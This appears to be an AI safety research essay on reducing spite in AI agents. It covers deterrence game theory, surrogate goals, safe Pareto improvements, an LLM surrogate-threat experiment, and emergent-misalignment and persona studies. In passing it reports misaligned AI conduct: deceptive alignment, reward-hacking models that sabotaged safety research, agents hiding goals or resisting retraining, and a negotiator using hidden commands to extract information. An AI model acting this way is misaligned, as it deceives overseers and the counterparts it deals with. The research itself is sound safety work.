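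Attitudes to risk also move the threshold. An entrant that values the square of its payoff, and therefore likes gambling, stays out only if x is above 0.75. One that values the square root stays out once x is above 0.29. People may also misjudge probabilities. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019), which is about drink-driving, uses a theory in which people give too much weight to small chances of punishment and too little to large ones. Rare punishment would deter such opponents more than its probability suggests, and frequent punishment would deter them less. AI agents may or may not share this tendency.

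### Milder and shorter punishment

An incumbent that can control how hard it fights doesn't need to randomise. Suppose a price war's damage is proportional to its length. A war lasting 51% of the season would lower each firm's payoff by 1.02, leaving the entrant with 0.98, slightly less than it would get by staying out. The joint loss would again be 2.04, but it would never reach the 4 lost in a full-season war, and entrants could learn the penalty from a single example. Random punishment is therefore most useful when the response is all or nothing, such as publishing a secret.

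Law enforcement has sometimes favoured the opposite approach, in which a heavier penalty makes up for a lower chance of punishment. Making the penalty four times as large and a quarter as likely leaves the expected penalty unchanged. But each punishment then does four times as much damage, including any imposed by mistake. This makes the approach a poor choice for an AI agent that might misidentify an offender or misread an accident as an attack.

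A fixed limit also stops the agent from fighting indefinitely against an opponent that will never give in. But some offenders will accept the penalty because they gain more from the offense. An entrant that could earn 3 by sharing the market would still make a net profit after a price war lasting half the season. The agent could threaten a longer war against entrants with more to gain, but it would have to estimate their gains, and a vengeful or overcautious agent might overestimate them.

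### Refusing or leaving

An agent's threat to stop dealing with a cheater is easy to believe. If the agent expects to be cheated again, it is better off staying away, so it doesn't need a desire for revenge to follow through.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that, in theory, agents can avoid being exploited without any punishment beyond withholding cooperation. The agents are programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma once. By reasoning about what they can prove about each other, they can cooperate even with programs that aren't identical to themselves, but they never cooperate with one that defects against them. Developers couldn't use this method now because it is much harder to prove things about large neural networks.

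Refusal can also sustain cooperation in groups. Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, cite earlier analyses which found that refusing to help people with bad reputations usually works better than paying to punish them. In their own model, a player can give another a benefit of b at a cost of c to itself. Some players never help. Reciprocators help after someone has helped them, and otherwise help only partners with good reputations. Without punishment, the two types can coexist, with reciprocators making up

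(b − 2c)/(b − c)

of the population. This is three-quarters if help is worth five times its cost, but zero if it is worth only twice its cost. Letting reciprocators punish raises their share. It also raises average welfare when help is valuable enough and punishment does enough damage for what it costs the punisher. The model assumes that players never misjudge a reputation, so it leaves out the harm from punishing the wrong player.

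Refusal protects an agent only if the offender wants something from it. An entrant in Selten's game doesn't need the incumbent's help, and a seller who cheats in the last deal already has the buyer's money. Even in a continuing relationship, the threat of refusal may be too weak. Suppose cheating gains the seller 6 and each honest deal earns it 2. Losing the buyer outweighs the gain only if the seller expects more than three further deals and can't easily find another customer. Buyers could strengthen the threat by sharing records of who cheated. They could also reduce the gain from cheating by checking a sample before paying.

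### Enforcement by a third party

In the example of the junk dataset, a marketplace could hold the buyer's payment until it had checked the data. The seller would then gain nothing by cheating, and the buyer would have nothing to avenge. A platform or court could also fine the seller. Even if the buyer and seller never met again, it would have an instrumental reason to do so, because the fine would help deter cheating in other cases and, unlike Selten's incumbent, it has no known last case.

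This moves the job of carrying out threats to an institution, which has to do it reliably. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* finds that when an authority can't formally commit to monitoring, severe penalties work only if it is committed to gathering information. An authority that values what it learns will monitor more than the immediate benefit justifies, which helps keep its threat credible.

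*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) models players who can agree to contribute to a shared project, with an institution that punishes those who agree and then defect. Beyond some point, making the punishment stronger has no further effect on cooperation. If too few players sign up, no agreement forms and the institution punishes nobody, so the rules for joining matter as well as the size of the punishment.

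Penalties can become less effective as they grow. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) models a judge who infers guilt from several people's reports. In this model, the chance that any offence occurs is lowest at a moderate penalty. Lowering a very high penalty can make the reports more informative, but those who still offend may then commit more offences. The quality of reports would matter a great deal to an enforcer for AI agents, since an agent could easily produce many false complaints.

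Where there is no enforcer, agents could share the work of punishing. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) finds that punishers who act only some of the time can spread through an evolving population, even when constant punishers can't. In a group of five, if each member punished with a probability of only 13%, an offender would face a 51% chance of punishment. But there would also be about a 13% chance that two or more members would punish the offender, so the group would need some coordination to keep the response proportionate. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, reports that the best results depend on carefully adjusting both how often and how severely players punish.

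### Rejecting unfair offers

In a negotiation, an agent can protect itself by walking away from a bad deal. Suppose two agents have 10 points to divide. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. An agent that accepts anything will get very small offers. Rejecting everything below 5 makes an agent hard to exploit, but then both get nothing whenever the proposer thinks a slightly lower offer is fair.

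*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a compromise in which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. In the paper's example, both sides get 12 from a fair bargain and 8 if they fail to agree. The agent should refuse a bargain that gives it 11 and the other side 13, because accepting would reward the other side for its demand. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, which is still better for both than no agreement. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

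Yudkowsky's 2013 post doesn't suggest rejecting offers at random. Samin (2024), in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, explains that version, which he takes from Yudkowsky's later fiction. If 5 is fair and the proposer offers y, it keeps 10 − y when the agent accepts. The agent should therefore accept with a probability just below

5/(10 − y).

| Offer | Highest acceptance rate | Proposer expects | Agent expects |
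|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 5 | 0.56 |

At exactly these rates, the proposer gains nothing by making an unfair offer, and at slightly lower rates it loses. The agent still accepts most unfair offers, so an honest disagreement usually ends in a deal.

Against a proposer that always offers 2, the agent would earn more by always accepting than by following the rule. Training against fixed proposers would therefore teach it to accept, just as training against fixed extorters teaches agents to submit. The rule can earn more than always accepting only if the proposers in the training population adapt to rejection.

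Repeated offers also let a proposer exploit the agent. If the agent randomly rejects a first offer but will accept a fair one afterwards, the proposer can begin by demanding 9. If the agent accepts that half the time and settles for 5 otherwise, the proposer averages 7. In the comments on his post, Samin suggests rejecting every early offer and randomly accepting or rejecting only the final one. Another commenter replies that a proposer may improve its offer for honest reasons, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought, and that the agent can't always tell this from a tactic.

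The rule also doesn't determine what is fair, so it can support an unfair demand. *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that a responder could choose acceptance rates that favour itself. An agent that claimed 8 as its fair share would accept an even split at most 40% of the time, and a purely self-interested proposer would do best to give in. If two agents each sincerely believed they deserved 6, at least a third of their negotiations would fail.

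Extending the rule to threats is harder. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides do better if the target pays than if the threatener carries out the threat. Samin applies his rule to Chicken. If one driver commits to going straight, it gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. A fair arrangement would give each driver 2. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time, so the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than it would get from the fair arrangement. However, 3% of such confrontations still end in a crash.

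The crash rate can be this low because crashing hurts the driver that made the threat. Suppose a threatener gains d if the target gives in, loses k if it carries out the threat, and gets nothing if it makes no threat. The threat is unprofitable only if the target gives in with probability below k/(d + k). If d is 6 and k is 2, the target must give in less than a quarter of the time. If k is 0, any chance of giving in makes the threat profitable, so the target must always refuse and may suffer the full harm every time. Surrogate goals, which would redirect such threats towards something harmless, could help in this case.

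One commenter on Samin's post raises a more basic objection. A target refuses to give in to threats so that threateners will learn not to make them, but a threatener can also ignore that refusal so that targets will learn to give in. A rule of refusing to be swayed doesn't determine which of them adapts.

### Would less spiteful agents get worse deals?

The argument that began this section also counts against reducing spite at all. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that if competitors see an aligned AI, one that shares its developers' goals, as less spiteful, they will probably offer it worse deals. They expect the effect to be small because competitors may not notice the change or respond to it. They also think that reducing spite is most likely to matter when alignment has failed. Worse deals for a misaligned AI don't hurt the people trying to control it. On balance, they think reducing spite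 is moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

The claim that competitors won't notice is the weakest part of this reply. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably showed restraint, its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost every game. Agents that meet often, or whose developers publish their weights, would be even easier to study. The point about misaligned AI also does little to reassure a developer who expects its agent to be aligned.

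But Payne's models were responding to GPT-5.2's restrained behavior, and reducing spite need not make an agent behave that way. An agent that no longer values revenge can still refuse to deal with cheats and impose a moderate penalty on them. In the entry game with imperfect estimates, the incumbent that fought 60% of the time earned slightly more than the one that always fought. So the objection is strong against training an agent never to punish, but much weaker against training it to punish in moderation.

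Negotiations between AI agents partly support the fear of worse terms. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people competed by writing instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Another model scored how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Among completed deals, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. However, warm agents reached agreement more often, and in the negotiations over tenancies and jobs, where a good deal could benefit both sides, they earned more overall as a result.

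The agent with the best combined results prepared carefully before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81% of the time, ranking in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. An agent can evidently be firm about terms without antagonising the other side. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands to make its counterparts reveal their positions, and they were among the least satisfied.

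These results are only indirect evidence about spite. A cold or dominant negotiator may have no wish to hurt anyone. The agents could walk away but had no way to punish each other, and each negotiation was a single encounter, so they couldn't build reputations for retaliating. Because the participants wrote their own instructions, something other than warmth in the warmer prompts might explain the difference.

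A more direct test would compare one agent before and after training to reduce spite, having checked that both versions punish cheating equally well. New opponents would negotiate with each version, and half of them would be told which one they faced. If the less spiteful version got worse offers only from opponents who were told, that would support the claim that competitors often fail to notice the difference. If its offers were as good as the original version's whether or not opponents were told, the developer would have little reason to keep the spite.

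## Surrogate goals: giving threats a harmless target

An agent that refuses to give in to a threat can still suffer the harm if the threatener follows through. A surrogate goal is an extra goal meant to make carrying out the threat harmless. It leads the agent to care about something that its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, doesn't mind losing, so that threateners can target that instead.

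*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have told his agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on such advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead and would be just as likely to get her way. But if the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

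Suppose that Bob's departure is worth $200 to Alice and costs him $300, and that the advertisements would cost him $500. Bob's agent gives in to 40% of threats, and Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | $20 | $20 |
| Bob's average loss | $420 | $120 |

Bob still loses $120 on average because his agent sometimes gives in. Baumann pointed out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, though an agent can combine it with other defences. His 2017 post was the first published account of the idea. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

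### What would make a threatener switch

Alice will threaten to burn money only if it works at least as well as threatening to advertise. If Bob's agent gave in to the new threat only 30% of the time, Alice would lose $10 on average by making it, so she would go back to threatening to advertise. If the agent cared far more about burnt money than about advertisements, she would switch to the new threat, but she would also have more power over Bob.

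If Bob's agent cares exactly as much about both threats, and both take Alice the same resources, she has no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could break the tie by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. The drawback is that the agent would then also respond differently to threateners who haven't noticed its surrogate goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes another way to break the tie in its April 2026 research agenda. The agent is equally likely to give in to a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener y and to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost r × y. If r is 1.05, a threat to burn $100 has the same effect on the agent as a threat to spend $105 on advertisements, so Alice has a small reason to switch to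 the surrogate threat. The agent could respond this way without any broader change in its values.

Bob may not know how large r has to be, because he can only estimate what the advertisements would cost Alice. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $140, and only Alice knows it. If the agent treats burning $100 like the advertising campaign, Alice will still prefer to advertise half the time. If burning $80 is enough, she will prefer to advertise only a quarter of the time. But a cheaper threat is also easier to profit from. Threatening to burn $100 is profitable if the agent gives in more than 33% of the time, while threatening to burn $80 is profitable above 29%. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identified this trade-off, in which deflecting more threats means bargaining from a weaker position. Baumann's later *Surrogate goals and private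 information* (2019) models private information mathematically.

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money. If she thinks Bob is bluffing, she will threaten to advertise, and the surrogate goal won't have helped him. Convincing her could be difficult, because people usually work out what an agent values by watching what it does, and Bob doesn't want his agent to spend its time preventing money from being burnt. Once the agent has the goal, it also has a motive to hide it, since Alice can't exploit a goal she doesn't know about. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building AI systems whose goals others can inspect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies the related case of commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards.

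Baumann recommends that agents with different original goals adopt different surrogate goals. If a thousand agents all cared about burnt banknotes, Alice could threaten all of them with one fire, whereas an advertising campaign against Bob hurts only Bob. Baumann also recommends a target that a threatener can scale up, so that anyone who wants to make a bigger threat can burn more money rather than also run the advertisements. The surrogate goal could apply only when someone makes a threat, so that it doesn't interfere with ordinary work, but the agent would then need to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

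### Safe Pareto improvements

Bob's instruction helps him without hurting Alice, and he doesn't have to predict how the dispute would have ended. It is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines as a change to the instructions people give their representatives that leaves everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives would have played.

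Their main example involves two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. By default, both countries raise armies, and they go to war if both commissions demand the desert.

| A country's payoff | The other country demands | The other country yields |
|---|---|---|
| It demands | −3 | 2 |
| It yields | 0 | 1 |

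The countries could instead send only their leaders. If neither had an army and both leaders demanded the desert, there would be no war and each country would get 1. But neither will disarm alone, because a country with an army could invade one without. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both governments tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same table as before, so they should make the same demands. If the leaders clash, though, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each government gives this instruction only if the other does too.

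The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require an estimate of how often they clash. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

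Some disputes have no harmless substitute for a clash, but partial improvements may still be possible. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyse a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9. The drivers agree to play a symbolic copy of the game first and let its result determine what they do in the real one. After a symbolic crash, they randomise between really crashing and both swerving, which raises each driver's average payoff to −2. The agreement also includes payments between the drivers after the other symbolic outcomes. Overall, every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so a driver who goes straight while the other swerves still gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe improvements substantially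 more common and larger.

These guarantees fail if the players demand more because they expect conflict to be less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard. An agent might demand 60% of a resource if it expects its opponent to accept a harmless form of conflict, but only 50% if it expects the opponent to refuse. If the opponent unexpectedly refuses, the higher demand could cause a real conflict. This is a reason to give an agent its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that already minds burnt money has a reason not to provoke threats to burn it.

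### Threats the agent makes

A surrogate goal protects an agent's principal from other agents' threats. It may not make the agent itself less vengeful or the agent's own threats less harmful.

The closest counterpart for threats the agent makes is a willingness to target other agents' surrogate goals. Suppose the buyer of the dataset warns the seller that it will destroy the seller's files if the data is junk, even though the buyer would lose 3 by doing so. If the seller's agent cares as much about the buyer burning 3 as about losing the files, the buyer could threaten to burn 3 instead. An instrumental punisher should agree to this, because it only wants the threat to work. A developer could train an agent to make the harmless threat whenever the other side has a credible surrogate goal and the agent would lose no more by carrying out that threat than the original one.

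This arrangement works only if the seller's agent is the one deciding whether to cheat. The prospect of burnt money deters the agent but not the seller's owner, who doesn't care about the buyer's money.

A vengeful agent also has a reason to reject a harmless target. Suppose Alice values each dollar that Bob loses at 10 cents. Advertisements that lose him $500 are then worth $50 to her as revenge, which reduces their effective cost from $100 to $50. She would switch to burning money only if burning $50 or less had the same effect on Bob's agent. This assumes that Alice wants to hurt Bob himself. If upsetting his agent would satisfy her, burning money might work equally well, since the agent does mind it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a vengeful model would want to hurt the other agent or the person it represents. If it would want to hurt the person, making agents less vengeful would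 also make other agents' surrogate goals more effective.

Agents could also agree on a less harmful way to fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of agents that bargain as usual but, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a more general method called renegotiation, in which agents keep their original demands but move to an outcome that is better for both if those demands clash. In one of the Center's examples, one AI demands half the control over a successor system's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. They could agree beforehand that, if neither backs down, both will try to seize control without using the device, which would still be a serious conflict but a much less destructive one.

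### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he pays for a listing in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas.

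The model had to choose whether to give in, and the researchers collected 20 answers to each threat. They compared how often a model with the surrogate goal gave in to surrogate threats with how often the original model gave in to ordinary ones.

First, though, they had to adjust the models' normal behaviour. In early tests, some models never gave in to threats, so they would have treated both kinds alike without any intervention. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The final prompt instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore any that wouldn't harm the user.

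The researchers compared four ways to add the surrogate goal:

- Prompting explained the idea and asked the model to adopt the goal.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- Three-step scaffolding used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- The last method used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

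Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with three-step scaffolding close behind. Prompting did much worse. The scaffolding keeps the steps separate so that the model deciding whether to give in is never told that the original threat was harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues suspected that this information would make the model less likely to give in.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to prompting. The prompted models were told to take threats to burn money seriously, but they were also told, as a general rule, to ignore threats that wouldn't harm the user. In the scaffolded version, the responding model received only the translated threat, so it didn't face this contradiction.

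A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. Three-step scaffolding shifted the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 points, and prompting by a little over 5, or more than 10 if the models answered without reasoning first. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

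The models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, training it on about two-thirds of the scenarios and testing it on the other 32. Its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios because it refused many of the translation requests. The effects may therefore be much larger or smaller in current models.

The experiment mainly tested equal concern. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that the two threats had equal costs, and no threatener had to decide whether to believe the surrogate goal was real or which threat to make. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents manage to extract with each kind of threat.

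### Whether further training would remove the goal

Bob's agent sometimes gives up his market to prevent something that wouldn't hurt him. If later training rewards the agent based only on Bob's actual losses, it gets −300 for giving in to a threat to burn money and 0 for refusing. Training would reinforce the refusals, and the surrogate goal could gradually disappear. This is an inference from how such training works, since Oesterheld and colleagues didn't report training the models further after adding the goal.

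Once the agent gave in to fewer than a third of the threats to burn money, those threats would no longer be profitable. If it still gave in to 40% of threats to advertise, Alice would go back to threatening to advertise, and Bob's average loss per threat would rise from $120 to $420. Training might not correct this if Alice switched only in later episodes, because the updates wouldn't connect her switch to the earlier refusals. If the threateners in training never switched, the damage would first appear after deployment.

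Baumann also points out that an agent might want to remove its surrogate goal to avoid threats against it. He suggests that the agent could commit to keeping its modified values. But he is discussing an agent that deliberately rewrites its goals, and training could remove a surrogate goal without the agent wanting to lose it.

The simplest remedy would be to count surrogate losses as real ones during training. If the agent loses 500 points of reward whenever Alice burns the money after a refusal, then both kinds of threat give the same reward for the same response, and the agent has no incentive to respond to them differently. The penalty should apply only to money burned to carry out a threat, or the agent might learn to protect banknotes in general.

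Scaffolding alone wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer freezes the detection and translation steps but keeps training the model that responds, which can't distinguish a translated surrogate threat from a real one. If half the threats are surrogates, refusing loses Bob $250 on average and giving in loses him $300, so the model would learn to refuse every threat. It would still treat both kinds alike, but Bob would lose the full $500 whenever the threat was real. Scoring surrogate losses as real would prevent this too.

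A developer might instead try to protect the goal by forbidding any change to the agent's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it needs one. For example, an AI that may change its values only with human approval couldn't add a surrogate goal during a conflict that had left no humans to ask. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, though the developer would have to make sure a misaligned AI couldn't use the exception to change its other values.

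The Center on Long-Term Risk has also started to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to do this, but the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the work is limited by very small capacity. These tests wouldn't detect a surrogate goal weakening, but a developer could do so by repeating the paired threats after each stage of training. If the agent gave in less often to threats to burn money but just as often to threats to advertise, the developer could restore the goal before threateners noticed.

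## Whether a trained disposition lasts and carries over

Later training could remove an agent's restraint about revenge without anyone noticing, just as it could remove a surrogate goal. Suppose a developer has trained the cheated buyer to leave the seller's files alone when destroying them would achieve nothing. The buyer might still take revenge in a kind of dispute it never met in training. Further training, perhaps to make it a tougher negotiator, might make it vengeful again. The buyer might also turn out to have goals its developer never intended, and whether those included hurting others would then matter a great deal.

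Developers can use current models to study whether a trained disposition carries over to new situations and lasts through later training. Unintended goals are harder to study, because the main worry is about future AIs that could hide them.

### If the agent's goals go wrong

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that a developer who failed to give an AI the right goals might still be able to keep spite out of it, because some properties may be easier to influence than others. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, might be an unnatural property that training rarely produces, while a lack of spite could be common under some training methods.

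Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how an AI gets its goals. The accounts differ on path dependence, which is how much the result of training depends on the path training took.

If path dependence is high, the AI first picks up rough motives that tend to earn reward, such as "harm agents that take my things". By the time these motives settle into a coherent goal, the AI understands its training well enough to behave as its developers want so that it can pursue the goal after deployment. Rewarding good behaviour at this stage would no longer change the goal. The developer therefore has to shape the early motives, which requires predicting which motives a training process will produce and whether the resulting goal will be more or less spiteful.

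Either prediction could prove impossible. Neural networks might not form motives about other agents' preferences at all, even after long training in games where interests partly conflict. Systems trained in environments designed to produce particular motives might also not generalise as predicted. Or final goals might consistently lack the relevant features of the early motives. For example, agents that learned to harm others in many situations might never come to value harm for its own sake. That would be good news, but it would make efforts to shape the early motives pointless. Macé and colleagues think establishing this would take huge advances in the understanding of neural networks.

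If path dependence is low, the outcome depends only on the training objective and the model's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to find some solutions rather than others. A developer could still help by choosing a less adversarial objective, such as one that rewards absolute scores instead of relative ones.

Shaping training in this way works only if the model adopts something close to the training objective and applies it as intended in new situations. The model might instead be deceptively aligned, meaning it has some other goal and performs well in training only to further that goal later. Such a model would perform well under almost any objective, so a kinder objective wouldn't reliably give it a kinder goal. Evidence that path dependence is low and that inductive biases favour deceptive alignment would suggest that this approach will fail.

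The proposed experiment on the order of training games could give some evidence about path dependence. If copies that saw the same episodes in different orders ended up equally vengeful, the order would seem to matter little. If the copy that faced exploiters first stayed harsher, its early motives would seem to have lasted. Neither result would show what happens when an AI deliberately protects its goals from training.

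Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in misaligned AIs. They think trying is worth some effort because current knowledge doesn't strongly rule out success and some of the measures may take few resources.

### Traits that come in bundles

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the work by Macé and colleagues, first focused on measurement. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed identifying the properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict, then testing current systems for them. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a later shift towards understanding how such properties emerge and how to steer them. This agenda also puts more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, because the Center now considers motives for causing suffering outside conflict as well.

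Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, loosely define a persona as a collection of correlated propensities. A model that learns to predict human text learns which traits tend to occur together. They argue that training it to be an assistant mostly recombines personas it already has. If this training rewards one trait, the model may therefore also start to show unrewarded traits that usually accompany it.

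*What is malevolence?* counts vengefulness and spitefulness as malevolent traits and reports that most such traits occur together in people. If language models have learned the same correlation, an agent rewarded for ruthless bargaining could become vengeful without ever being rewarded for revenge.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic attributes this to the model inferring what sort of character would cheat. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, Claude no longer expressed a desire for world domination, because cheating on request is poor evidence of a bad character.

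A developer could try the same approach in games that require harsh play by telling the agent that the exercise calls for it. Nobody seems to have tested this with retaliation. The agent might learn to punish only when someone asks it to, and would then have no deterrent in ordinary use.

Personas may also become less important as training changes. Anthropic suggests that longer and more intensive training after the text-prediction stage could make AIs less like the characters in human text. Warncke and colleagues add that strong optimisation might always produce certain propensities because they are useful, whatever persona the model started with. Retaliation that protects an agent's score could be one such propensity.

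### How far antisocial traits spread

Much of the evidence on personas comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect with personality questionnaires in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad is psychologists' name for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others strategically). They trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to give the highest-scoring answers for each trait. The Machiavellian questionnaires had only 36 items, and the combined set for all three traits had about 140.

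The researchers then gave the models dilemmas in which neither the consequences nor a moral rule could justify causing harm. The original models endorsed the harm 22.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for models trained on the combined set and 54.0% for those trained on the 36 Machiavellian items. Training on one trait also raised scores for others. Models trained only on narcissism scored 3.81 out of 5 for Machiavellianism and 3.69 for narcissism, up from 2.73 and 2.65. Training on the opposite answers lowered the scores for all three traits.

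This evidence applies to vengefulness only by analogy. None of the tests scored retaliation separately, and the models learned by imitating written answers, not by playing against other agents.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, measured retaliation with only one question. They artificially strengthened three patterns in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, without training it. The patterns were associated with manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. On a five-point scale, the model's willingness to retaliate against a public insult rose from 2.00 to 3.40, and its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2.00 to 4.00. But its answers to two questions about deceiving people stayed at the lowest score, so these antisocial traits didn't all change together.

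Of the three patterns, only acting without consequences increased retaliation on its own, and only to 2.40. This result comes from one model, with five trials per condition. The question also doesn't establish the motive, since a model might answer a public insult to deter onlookers.

Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that the internal pattern that controlled the effect most strongly was one they call a toxic persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends mainly on how similar a new situation is to the training data. Before any harmful training, they compared a model's internal activity on each test prompt with its average activity on the training data. The further a prompt was from that average, the less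 evil the model's response tended to be after that training. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, although they chose the layer of each network where it was strongest.

The format of the data mattered too. Li and colleagues found that rewriting medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average, even though the content stayed the same. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance from the training data made no difference. They conclude that narrow training does something other than switch the model to an evil persona.

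An agent that learns revenge in a bargaining game could retaliate in almost any task if the training changed its persona. If transfer instead depends on how similar the tasks are, the risk is greatest in tasks that resemble the game, such as procurement and contract disputes. Similarity would also limit how far restraint spreads, so an agent that learned to forgive in games with numerical payoffs might not forgive in an email exchange.

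Dispositions learned through reinforcement learning are less certain to carry over to other behavior. Anthropic's coding models became broadly misaligned, but *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned in other ways.

The most relevant experiment would train a model on competitive games and then test it for spite in other settings. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, which include zero-sum games, generalises to spitefulness. It had not yet published the results.

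### Better examples and better reasons

If human-written text gives a model its starting dispositions, a developer could change the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They removed most discussion of AI from one mixture. To two others they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in one and well in the other. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

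| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The scenarios involved behavior such as deception and power-seeking, not revenge. By analogy, a developer could add stories in which an AI that has been cheated responds firmly and then lets the matter drop. In this experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing text. Removing stories about revenge could also make a model worse at predicting when other agents will retaliate.

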